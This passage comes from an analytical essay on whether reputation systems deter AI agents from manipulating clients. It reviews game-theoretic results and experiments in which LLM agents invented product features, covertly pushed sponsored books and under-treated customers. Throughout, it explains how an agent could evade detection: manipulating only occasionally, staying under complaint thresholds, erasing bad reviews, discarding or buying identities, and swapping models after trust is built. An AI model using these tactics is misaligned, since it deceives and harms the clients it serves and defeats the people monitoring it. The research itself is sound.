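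An agent that manipulates less often can manipulate more people before it is exposed. If it manipulates in every dealing, complaints take an average of about 66 dealings to shift the odds against it by a factor of 100. If it manipulates in one dealing in ten, they take about 4,640 dealings, of which 464 are manipulative.

An agent that manipulates only occasionally might lose nothing even if it were exposed. Clients who knew its habits would still have reason to trust it, as they would an agent that is honest two times in three, and it would earn 2.1 instead of the 2 it gets from complete honesty. Reputation in this game stops an agent from manipulating most of its clients, but gives it little reason to avoid manipulating the remaining few.

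Better signals help a great deal. Suppose an auditor flags 1% of honest dealings and half of manipulative ones. An agent that manipulates a tenth of its clients is then flagged in 5.9% of its dealings, and the figure of 4,900 dealings falls to about 140.

### Why reputations disappear

Noisy signals also prevent a strategic agent's reputation from lasting forever. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if the player's type were known.

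In their basic model, the agent is either the honest type or a strategic one and never changes. Its clients are short-lived, and everyone can see whether they trusted it. The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- Every signal is possible after any conduct, so a complaint never proves manipulation.
- Clients could identify any constant pattern of conduct from enough signals.
- Clients have a single best response to the honest type, and a strategic agent would gain by not being honest when they respond that way.

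The complaint example meets all three conditions. If the agent is strategic, then in every Nash equilibrium the probability clients assign to it being the honest type eventually falls to zero.

The argument is simplest when the agent's behavior depends only on its current reputation. Suppose clients were sure that even a strategic agent would treat the next client honestly. A complaint from that client would not change anyone's beliefs, because an honest agent and a strategic one would be equally likely to draw it. A strategic agent would then lose nothing by manipulating the client, so it would. It must therefore manipulate at least some of the time at every level of reputation. As a result, it keeps drawing slightly more complaints than an honest agent would, and clients eventually notice the difference.

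The general proof assumes that the reputation does not disappear and derives a contradiction. Clients' beliefs must eventually settle, because Bayesian observers cannot expect their own estimates to move in a predictable direction. If the probability they assign to the honest type settles above zero, they must have come to believe that both types behave the same way, since otherwise the signals would still be separating the two. They then trust the agent in every dealing. The agent eventually works out that this trust will last a long time, whatever complaints come in. It then does better by manipulating, which contradicts the clients' belief that it behaves like the honest type.

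Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations wear away only when clients get noisy signals of an agent's conduct. When everyone sees the conduct itself, the fear of exposure can keep a strategic agent honest forever. With noisy signals, one small lapse barely hurts a well-regarded agent's reputation. If clients are 99% sure that an agent is the honest type, and think a strategic one would always manipulate, a complaint lowers their estimate only to 97%. But the agent has the same reason to lapse again and again, and the lapses together reveal that it is strategic.

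### How an agent can earn well and still lose its reputation

Gossner's bound guarantees a patient strategic agent a high payoff, even though Cripps and colleagues proved that its reputation will eventually disappear. The results are compatible because the payoff is calculated at the start of the game, and clients' beliefs in the distant future hardly affect it. A more patient agent cares more about later periods, but the limit on the number of distrustful clients does not depend on patience, so a patient enough agent can recover its early losses while its reputation is still good.

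Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with the signal that is right two times in three. If clients were certain of the agent's type, it would manipulate in every period and earn 1. If clients think there is any chance that the agent is the honest type, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least 1¾ in every equilibrium. Yet in some of those equilibria, it is almost certain that the agent will eventually manipulate every client and no client will trust it from then on.

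Cripps and colleagues observe that clients' outcomes depend on when they arrive. Those who come while the agent still has a reputation to protect may do well, but those who come much later face an agent known to be strategic. A client who joins a marketplace partway through its life may not know which period it is in. A reputation can matter permanently only if something keeps renewing the doubt about the agent's type, such as software updates that might change it.

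Clients may also get evidence about an agent's type from sources other than its conduct. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a version of the product-choice game in which everybody sees how the agent behaves and, in each period, a noisy public report on whether it is the honest type. An independent test of an AI model's dispositions would be a report of this kind. More accurate reports reduce the payoff that a strategic agent is guaranteed from building a reputation. If each report is wrong 40% of the time, a very patient agent is still guaranteed about 1.77. If reports are wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee is only 1.02, and below an error rate of about 22% there is none.

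### Clients who learn from other clients

So far, every client has seen all the signals about the agent's past conduct. But in many markets, buyers notice what other people buy and hear details from only a few of them. Pei (2020) wanted to explain in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* why buyers in some developing countries keep distrusting sellers of malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder. In Pei's model, each buyer sees every earlier buyer's choice but only the seller's conduct in the last *K* periods.

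Pei proved that reputation can then fail completely. For any finite *K*, if the initial probability of the honest type is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the seller earns no more than in the worst pure-strategy equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the product-choice game, that payoff is 1. The result holds however patient the seller is.

The equilibrium starts with distrust. If the agent manipulated the last client, the next one always distrusts it. If it was honest, the next one trusts it with a small probability *r*. Once a client has trusted it, the agent stays honest and clients keep trusting it. Being honest with a distrustful client lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and, with probability *r*, raises it by 1 in every later period. The agent is indifferent between honesty and manipulation when *r* × δ/(1 − δ) equals 1, where δ is its discount factor. At δ = 0.99, *r* is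 about 1%, so an agent that is always honest waits for about 100 clients on average before one trusts it. At δ = 0.999, it waits for about 1,000. However patient the agent is, the losses it expects while waiting cancel the gains it expects from being trusted.

Lengthening the record does not rule out this equilibrium if the record's length is still fixed. Information about the current dealing does help. Pei showed that a seller with only two possible actions can secure the full payoff in every equilibrium if and only if each buyer gets a private signal that sometimes proves the seller is being honest in the current dealing. A regulator could provide this signal by inspecting a small random share of the products on sale and certifying the good ones, provided nobody can forge the certificates. Announcing only which inspected products are bad would not work, because a product without a warning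 might not have been inspected.

Clients may also learn about an adviser more slowly when they follow the advice. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, study an adviser who warns that a project will be difficult. A worker who tries the standard method despite the warning finds out whether it was correct. A worker who follows the advice and pays for a more intensive method succeeds either way, and so learns little about the adviser. In the paper's equilibrium, the adviser passes one such test and then holds back the next project. The incoming worker therefore never learns the standard method and chooses the intensive one when advice resumes. This can protect a poor adviser for a long time, though occasional outside assessments eventually end the protection. The paper studies a reputation for ability, not honesty, but clients who took expensive precautions on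 a manipulative adviser's word would have the same trouble checking it.

### Short memories

Some platforms show only recent totals. For example, eBay has published how many positive and negative ratings a seller received over the last six months, but not their exact timing (Pei 2023, *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*). In the paper's model, each client sees how often the agent took each action in its last *K* dealings, but not in what order. Clients do not see one another's choices or know how long the agent has been in business.

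Pei also assumes that honesty lowers the agent's payoff by less when the client trusts the agent. For example, good customer service may be cheaper to provide to people who bought the premium version of a product, because that version breaks down less often. The product-choice game used here narrowly fails this assumption, because honesty lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whether or not the client trusts it.

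Under these assumptions, a patient agent gets at least nearly the full payoff from honesty in every equilibrium, even if clients see only its last dealing. This holds because an agent never gains by spoiling a clean record and later restoring it. If restoring the record were worthwhile when clients trusted the agent less, keeping it clean would have been worthwhile when they trusted it more. A strategic agent therefore spoils a clean record at most once, and a client who doesn't know the agent's age thinks it unlikely to happen in the current dealing. With a 1% initial probability of the honest type and δ = 0.999, a client who sees a clean record puts the chance of manipulation at no more than about 10%.

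Longer records can be worse for clients. Suppose clients see an agent's last ten dealings and trust any agent that is honest at least half the time. The agent could then manipulate every tenth client. Each client would see one manipulation in the record and know that the agent was strategic, but would still trust it because the chance of being manipulated was only about one in ten. This is an equilibrium. If clients saw only the last dealing, they would distrust the agent after any manipulation, and manipulation would not be worthwhile for the agent.

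Pei proved that a patient agent is honest in almost all its dealings in every equilibrium if *K*, the number of past dealings on record, is below a certain cutoff. If *K* reaches the cutoff, there are also equilibria in which the agent is not. The cutoff is 1/(1 − *x*), rounded up, where *x* is the probability of honesty that clients require before they trust the agent. If they require 50%, the cutoff is 2, so only a record of one dealing guarantees honest conduct. If they require 90%, the cutoff is 10, so records of up to nine dealings do. A marketplace that wants to stop occasional manipulation might therefore do better to keep shorter records, although this depends on clients seeing what really happened. If a manipulated client complains only 15% of the time, a record of one dealing contains almost no information.

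### Records that the agent can erase

An agent may also be able to remove bad entries from its record. Sellers on online platforms sometimes bribe customers or threaten to sue them to get negative reviews deleted. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) cites a finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive even though many buyers were dissatisfied.

In this model, an honest type always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic type chooses its quality in each period and can then erase that period's entry at a lower cost than that of supplying high quality. Clients see only the entries that remain. They don't know how many are missing or how old the agent is, so an agent can show that it is honest only with a long list of good entries.

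The model treats patience and lifespan separately instead of combining them in a single discount factor. Patience is how much the agent values the next period if it is still operating, and lifespan depends on its chance of leaving after each period. Pei proved that, for any level of patience and any share of opportunistic agents, a long enough expected lifespan brings an opportunistic agent's payoff in every equilibrium close to the lowest it can be held to. In Pei's version of the product-choice game, that minimum is 0, and an agent known to be honest earns 1. If δ is 0.99 and erasing an entry lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, an opportunistic agent with a long enough lifespan earns at most about 0.005, and an honest agent with the same payoffs earns no more.

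The longer agents last, the more suspicious a short record is. Suppose nine agents in ten are honest, agents last for 1,000 dealings on average, and the dishonest ones manipulate every client and erase their records after each dealing. An honest agent has an empty record only in its first dealing, or about 0.1% of the time, while a dishonest one always has an empty record. A client who sees an empty record should therefore conclude that the agent has a less than 1% chance of being honest, even though 90% of agents are. If agents lasted ten times as long, that chance would be about a tenth as high.

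In equilibrium, not all opportunistic agents behave this way. Pei found that patient ones build up good records for a while, and that clients trust an agent more as its record grows. But an agent that can erase its mistakes can easily keep its current standing, so it will choose honesty only if each new entry raises clients' trust by enough. This limits how long it will keep building a reputation. The longer agents live, the less clients learn from each new entry, and the longer it takes to build a reputation. If agents live long enough, building one takes longer than an opportunistic agent would be willing to continue. Some opportunistic agents must then give up at the start and leave a manipulation visible on their record. They would do this only if they had almost nothing to gain from trying to build a reputation.

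Showing clients a shorter record does not solve the problem. Pei considered honest agents that commit in advance to disclosing only part of their history, such as their most recent dealings. If agents live long enough, no such policy lets an opportunistic agent earn appreciably more than it could if nobody disclosed anything. Shorter records therefore raise its payoff only where honest agents are so common that clients would trust a stranger with no record.

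## Manipulation that its victims do not notice

We have so far assumed that 15% of manipulated clients complain. Clients can report a late delivery because they know it was late. But manipulation works by changing what clients believe, so a manipulated client may think the agent gave good advice. Ratings are therefore likely to miss manipulation more often than they miss bad service.

### Satisfied victims

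Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Among readers who used a search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers told a chatbot to push sponsored titles, 61.2% of its users picked one, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When they also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% picked a sponsored title, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

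Chatbot users were more satisfied than search users, probably because of the chat format, since this was also true when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first. But steering did not make the experience worse. Steered readers who were offered a dollar in place of their book kept the book roughly a third of the time, about as often as the others. That share fell by only about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the rest. An agent that pushed inferior products might cause more regret.

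Ratings of real conversations also depend on whether users notice a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them, got a thumbs up more often than average. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their own values gave much lower ratings, but the researchers identified these cases partly by the regret they expressed. Most of these conversations probably involved flattery and over-reliance rather than deliberate manipulation, but a manipulator that left its victims with false beliefs could expect similar ratings.

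An honest agent may even get worse ratings than a dishonest one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user even against the facts. About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy or improve their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. They rated the most agreeable version about the same as the uninstructed one. This is a problem for the premise that reputation rewards honesty, because an agent seeking good ratings would have no reason to correct its clients.

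*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a chat. Participants who used it moved 78% less toward the belief that the agent was secretly promoting, and gave the agent lower ratings for its intentions, ethics and reliability. Ratings could therefore help deter manipulation if some other system detected it first. But the paper warns that such an interface might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator.

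### Services that buyers cannot judge

Credence goods are services that clients find hard to judge even after using them, such as car repairs, medical treatment and financial advice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes three ways for an expert to cheat. Under-treatment means selling a cheap service that does not solve the client's problem. Over-treatment means selling an expensive service when a cheap one would have been enough. Overcharging means providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one. Clients can notice under-treatment because they still have the problem. After over-treatment or overcharging, the problem is gone, so they may well leave a good review.

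Erlei and Meub simulated such a market with four experts and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1, over 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. In some markets, customers could recognize experts from earlier rounds and so remember how each had treated them, but could not see how the experts had treated anyone else.

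Being recognizable made little difference to the experts' honesty. Experts given no objective under-treated 87% of customers with big problems when customers could recognize the experts, and almost all when they could not. In an earlier experiment with people, the rates were 64% with recognition and 73% without. Experts told to maximize their own payoff under-treated everyone either way, whereas those told to care only about fairness rarely did.

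The customers could have punished under-treatment, since their earnings showed it, but they mostly chose experts by price and went back to cheap ones that had cheated them. When they could recognize self-interested experts, the four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by refusing to trade. Everyone knew when the game would end, and standard theory then predicts fraud in every round, so this is an imperfect test of reputation. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that AI clients will respond to an agent's record, even when they have seen the bad dealings themselves.

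### Why victims stay silent

A client who does notice manipulation may still not report it, because writing a review takes time and the benefit goes to other clients. Witkowski (2010), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, also mentions retaliation as a reason. Before 2008, eBay sellers could rate their buyers, and many seem to have waited for the buyer's rating and then returned the same one.

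Victims may also stay silent to protect their own reputations. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, study markets in which traders permanently stop dealing with anyone they learn has cheated. Traders in these markets trust each other because a known cheat would lose business everywhere. A trader who tells a partner that someone else cheated it also reveals that it has one fewer relationship to lose, which gives the partner less reason to trust it. The victim therefore does better by keeping quiet, even if it has proof. Ali and Miller prove that under this kind of ostracism, word of mouth supports no more trade than each pair of traders could sustain without it.

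The problem disappears if only one side can cheat. When a buyer has to pay first, the seller can withhold the goods if the payment is short, so the seller does not need to trust the buyer, and the buyer loses nothing by reporting other sellers. Similarly, a client who pays an adviser in advance has no reason to hide having been manipulated, but two AI agents that negotiate with each other may have one if each could mislead the other.

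Clients who deal with the same provider repeatedly may also tolerate some cheating. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) proposes a mechanism in which a provider can admit a failure and refund the client. If the provider claims that the service was good and the client disagrees, the complaint goes on the provider's record and the client pays a small fine. In one equilibrium, the provider always does its best and every report is true. In others, the provider sometimes cheats and the client still reports good service, partly to avoid the fine and partly because the provider is still better than the alternatives.

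Jurca and Faltings describe a pizza delivery service that charges 1 for a pizza that is worth 2 hot and 0 cold. A restaurant sells a reliably hot pizza for 1.2, so the customer gains 0.8 there. If the delivery service lets a share *x* of its pizzas go cold, the customer gains 2(1 − *x*) − 1 on average. This is at least 0.8 when *x* is at most 10%, so up to a tenth of the reports may be false. A better alternative to the delivery service would lower this limit.

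Clients can also build a reputation for honest reporting. If a client complains every time it is cheated, despite the fines, the provider eventually expects complaints and stops cheating that client. With Jurca and Faltings's numbers, a provider that thinks 20% of clients always report honestly will cheat such a client at most three times, and at 40% only once. But clients can build this reputation only if they know when the provider has cheated them.

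Another approach is to pay clients for honest reports, basing the payments on a comparison of two clients' reports about the same seller. Witkowski shows that this cannot work if everyone is sure that the seller is strategic and everyone knows how often it cheats, because one client's experience then gives no information about another's. It can work if there is some chance that the seller is a commitment type. A client who has a good experience then thinks that type is more likely, and so thinks the other client is more likely to have had a good experience too.

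The payments may have to be very large. Suppose one agent in ten is always honest, the rest are honest half the time, and clients have a bad experience in 5% of honest dealings and 15% of manipulative ones. A client then thinks there is a 9.7% chance that the other client had a bad experience if their own was bad, and a 9.5% chance if their own was good. If clients can gain $1 by lying in either direction, the platform has to pay each of them about $73 when both report a good experience and about $690 when both report a bad one. Even then, clients can only report what they noticed, so two clients who did not notice that an agent had manipulated them would each collect about $73.

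### A marketplace that sees only complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) simulated a marketplace whose operator cannot check what sellers claim. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) wrote the listings for 793,678 products from the catalogs of 3,350 brands. In each round, a merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. A feature that the merchant added counted as a fabrication if the full catalog record did not support it.

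Although the merchants were told to list only genuine features, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, and the most effective warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a worse reputation. When the merchants also had orders to beat their competitors, this warning cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but Gemma and Llama remained at 81% and 72%. These rates do not show how often the models would lie without this pressure, because one version of it told the merchants that their only objective was to be more attractive than their rivals, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers.

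Listings with invented features also sold better. The same four models chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with false features added. Llama chose the false listing nearly every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose it 80% of the time when it had one false feature and at least 90% when it had several. The models could not check the features and saw no seller ratings, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the listing with more features.

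No buyer in the simulation used a product and then decided whether to complain. Instead, a formula generated the complaints:

*D* = *mH* + *s*(1 − *H*) + noise.

Here *D* is the complaint rate and *H* is the harm. Harm is the fabricated share of the features a merchant adds, scaled by how many buyers it reaches. A misled buyer complains with probability *m*, and a satisfied one complains by mistake with probability *s*. The operator sees only *D*. Yang and colleagues therefore assumed that victims often notice false claims, which is plausible for a "waterproof" jacket that leaks but less so for cotton falsely sold as organic.

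Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, displayed as a rating of up to five stars. It recovers gradually over time, and complaints reduce it by

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

The number *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. A seller whose complaint rate stays below the threshold *τ* receives no penalty. In the study's main setting, satisfied buyers file complaints about 5% of the time and the threshold is 7.5%, so an honest seller normally faces no penalty. The operator can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest.

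The factor 1 + *λr* makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so they complain less often when it misleads them. If every complaint carried the same penalty, a trusted seller would be penalized less for each lie, although it reaches more buyers. The study sets *λ* at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy at the highest reputation as at the lowest. This adjustment is correct if the victims of the most trusted sellers complain about 22% as often as those of the least trusted. Yang and colleagues assumed that ratio and did not measure it.

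The researchers compared this rule, which they call CARP, with several others. The table shows what share of sales an honest merchant kept under each rule.

| Rule | Honest merchant's sales retained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Fixed penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Monitor that gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Average over the merchant's whole history | 96% |
| Alarm after excess complaints accumulate | 96% |
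| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

CARP also had the best overall results with all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. But in this comparison, all the merchants received a message when their ratings fell, and that message mattered a great deal.

### How much lying fits inside the band

A merchant can lie without penalty if its complaint rate stays below the threshold. Suppose it reaches as many buyers as possible, so that the harm equals the share of its added features that are false, *f*. If the threshold is 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints, the most it can get away with is

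*f* = 0.5*s*/(*m* − *s*).

If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a merchant can invent 10% of the features it adds. It can invent 25% if only 15% of misled buyers complain, and all of them if only 7.5% do. Yang and colleagues calculated that a fully rational liar would mislead 2.3% of buyers in their main setting. That share would rise to 8.8% if misled buyers complained 30% of the time, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common.

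Covert persuasion may be close to the point where the rule stops working. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 14.6% of readers noticed bias in the chatbot that hid its intent. Their figures imply that roughly 10% also noticed bias in the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. If clients complained at these two rates, an agent could use covert persuasion in nearly every dealing without penalty. The heavier penalty for trusted sellers wouldn't help, because it applies only to complaints above the threshold.

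Yang and colleagues told the models acting as merchants that the platform forgave a small number of complaints, and that they should lie as much as they could without exceeding that number. The merchants did not know the exact threshold and lied far too often to stay below it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A more capable agent might lie less and keep its reputation.

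### What made the merchants more honest

The study's most important test for deterrence compared four groups of merchants over six rounds.

| Group | Does lying lower its reputation? | Extra message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | None |
| Neutral message only | No | Review how you wrote your last listing |
| Penalty and neutral message | Yes | Review how you wrote your last listing |
| Penalty and warning | Yes | Your reputation and sales fell because of your last change, so reverse it |

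A merchant in the last group got the warning only after its reputation fell. The neutral messages were about as long and arrived in the same rounds, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being asked to reflect.

The neutral message made almost no difference, with or without the penalty. Fabrication fell only when merchants received both the penalty and the warning. When the warning stayed in place after the first drop, fabrication was lower by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two, compared with merchants who got the neutral message and no penalty. When the warning appeared only in the round after each drop, merchants went back to lying once their reputations recovered.

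Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. The merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales, and the warning never mentioned honesty or said which feature to remove. The merchants' explanations seem to support this interpretation. In 62% to 80% of their explanations, penalized merchants that got the warning said that a claim they had added had hurt their reputation or sales. Merchants that were told in every round how false claims lead to lost sales often gave the same explanation, but about half of the features they added were still false.

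But the merchants did not have to work out much themselves, because the warning attributed the drop to their last change and included an instruction to "reverse that specific change". Since they had mostly been adding false features, following this instruction would make their listings more honest even if they did not care about future sales. Their explanations are also weak evidence, because a merchant could produce one by repeating the warning.

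Giving the warning to merchants whose reputations had not fallen would be the obvious way to separate these explanations, but none of the four groups did this. However, Yang and colleagues report that when they showed a version of the message in every round, merchants became honest whether or not lying was penalized. This suggests that the message can change behavior without any real loss of reputation. Testing a message that reported only the drop, with no explanation or instructions, would also help.

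The merchants with the penalty and the neutral message are the best test of whether reputation deters lying on its own. They could see their own ratings and sales, and they knew that sales depended on ratings and that their goal was to maximize long-run sales, but they kept lying. Their instructions also said that leaving out a feature that rivals advertised would lose them buyers, which pushed them toward fabrication, and six rounds gave them little time to learn. Newer models might connect lying with lower future sales on their own, but these four did not, so the study is better evidence that agents will follow a well-timed instruction than that reputation deters them.

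Even the merchants that received the warning lied at first and stopped only after they were caught. An agent deterred by the prospect of a bad reputation would have been honest from the first round.

Someone also has to send the warning. A platform could do so if it runs the merchants' agents or can add messages to what they read. Otherwise the principal has to send it. The principal might notice the falling sales and tell the agent to stop lying, but also profits from any lies that buyers don't notice. The penalty can still protect buyers from an agent that never responds to it, because merchants with low ratings sell less.

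## Whose reputation it is: identities that can be discarded, copied, sold or updated

Even a marketplace that catches every lie has to record each one under some identity. The record deters manipulation only if whoever chose to manipulate suffers when that identity loses its reputation. The marketplace could attach an AI agent's record to at least five different identities, and each leaves the manipulator some way to avoid that loss.

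| What the record names | How the decision-maker can escape it |
|---|---|
| An account | The operator opens a new account, or buys one with good ratings |
| A running agent | The operator deletes it and starts a fresh copy with the same instructions |
| A model | The developer releases an update, or the operator switches to another model |
| A developer | The operator whose instructions caused the manipulation moves to another developer |
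| A principal | The principal sets up a new company, or hires someone else to run the agent |

The name that clients see may also belong to a party that makes none of the agent's decisions. In the ERC-8004 registry on the blockchain Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities when they were created. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, it transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

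### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

The simplest way to escape a bad reputation is whitewashing, which means dropping an identity and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how this harms everyone else. One of their examples is a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. After the members found her out, she turned up in a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another.

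In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. Each period, a fixed share of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Anyone can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated without cause in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can come back as a newcomer. Players could instead agree to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheating in theory, but a single malicious player or mistyped command would end all cooperation.

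In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose players stay for ten periods on average. An established player gains 1 unit by cheating a partner, but if it then changes its name, it is treated as a newcomer again. The loss from starting over cancels the gain if established players cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 units on average in its first period. It recovers half of that by cheating later newcomers, so it ends up about 0.53 units worse off than if names were permanent.

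| Average stay | How often established players cheat newcomers | Loss compared with permanent names |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 69% | 11% |
| 10 periods | 58% | 5% |
| 100 periods | 51% | 0.5% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which newcomers owe dues to established players. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to have something to lose, and letting them take the difference from newcomers wastes the least. Honest newcomers therefore lose out merely because whitewashing is possible, even though the dues make deliberate cheating unprofitable. The loss is small in a market where agents stay for a long time, but large in one full of disposable agents.

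In practice, newcomers' dues are often milder than being cheated. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for their checks to clear before the seller ships.

A marketplace could instead charge an entry fee for each new name. The fee itself wastes nothing, because someone else receives the money, but it works poorly when some players are much richer than others. Suppose losing a given sum matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. If players stay ten periods on average, a fee large enough to stop the rich from cheating would cost a poor player about 11 times what its whole stay is worth. Similarly, a fee that stops a large company from discarding accounts could keep out a hobbyist's agent.

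### When an update changes the agent

A developer can also change an agent while keeping its name. An update might turn an honest model into a manipulative one, or the reverse, without clients noticing. Economists have studied a similar problem in firms whose owners or key employees change without customers knowing. Mailath and Samuelson survey models in which a player's type occasionally changes.

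A reputation can then go through cycles. In a version of the product-choice game based on work by Phelan, clients see exactly how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of being replaced in each period, and half of all replacements are honest types. An agent that has just manipulated a client must be strategic, so the next client gives only a 2.5% chance that an honest type has since replaced it. While a strategic agent rebuilds its reputation, it manipulates just often enough that each client has an even chance of honest treatment. After four honest dealings in a row, clients believe there is a 66% chance that the agent is an honest type. A strategic agent then manipulates the next client for certain, and the cycle starts again. The agent can always rebuild its reputation, but the clients who trust it while it does so earn only 1.5 on average, half of what an always-honest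 agent would give them.

Rare replacements can also make a reputation permanent. When the type is fixed and signals are noisy, a strategic agent's reputation eventually disappears. But if an honest type may always have taken over since the last complaint, clients can never rule out that they are dealing with one. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson used this to derive a minimum payoff that holds after any record. If the complaint rates are still 5% and 15%, 1% of replacements are honest types and δ is 0.9999, an agent replaced every 1,000 dealings on average is guaranteed about 1.74. With a replacement every 100 dealings, the guarantee falls to about 0.69, which is less than the 1 it can get by manipulating everybody. Frequent replacements lower the guarantee because clients have to start learning again after each one.

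Clients' fear that an agent has been replaced by a worse one can give the agent a reason to behave well. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a competent firm wants to show customers that it isn't an inept one. If its owner could never change, customers would become so sure of its competence that one bad result would hardly affect their opinion, and the firm would stop making an effort. If an inept owner might have taken over unseen, customers keep watching the results. There is then an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes an effort, provided that effort costs it little enough. Similarly, clients who suspect that a recent update made an adviser manipulative would take each new complaint seriously. The model leaves out coordinated punishments, which could also keep the firm working.

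In all these models, replacement happens by chance, but a real developer chooses when to update. It could build a good reputation with a careful AI model, then swap in a more aggressive one while clients still trust the name. Publishing version numbers would reveal the change, but clients would still have to decide how much of the old record to count. If they ignore it, the agent has to earn their trust again as a newcomer after every update, whereas counting all of it lets the developer gain from the swap.

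### Names for sale

An operator can also buy a good record. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address but not its ratings.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers cannot see when a firm changes hands, names are always traded, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. Such an equilibrium would be fragile because, if clients believed that only honest operators bought well-rated accounts, they would trust every such account, and a manipulator would want one too.

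Selling names can also do some good. An agent with a published retirement date would normally have no reason to be honest in its last dealing, but if its operator can sell the account afterwards, a clean record stays valuable until the end. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis showed that a market for names gives owners near retirement as strong an incentive to work hard as young ones. Good names still do not reliably end up with good owners. But Filipovich (2000) found in several model economies that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

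The market that Tadelis describes can collapse if changes of ownership become public. Transfers of ERC-8004 tokens are public, so a careful client could ignore ratings from before a sale. But an owner can hide a sale by handing over the private key that controls the account, since the blockchain will then show no transfer.

### Many copies of one model

Thousands of copies of one model can deal with clients at the same time, so evidence about the model would accumulate much faster if a marketplace kept a single record for all of them. In the complaint example, an honest agent can meet up to 276 distrustful clients on average. For a hundred honest copies, the limit would be 27,600 in total if each had its own record, but only 276, or about three per copy, if they shared one.

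A shared record also gives the copies' principal more reason to be patient. Suppose the principal runs 100 copies that each deal with one client a day, and its discount factor is 0.9 per day. A copy with its own record gets no useful guarantee, because the principal cares about too few of that copy's future dealings. If all the copies' dealings go on one record in sequence, the discount factor between dealings is about 0.999. The principal is then guaranteed about 1.42 per dealing, compared with 1 from manipulating everybody.

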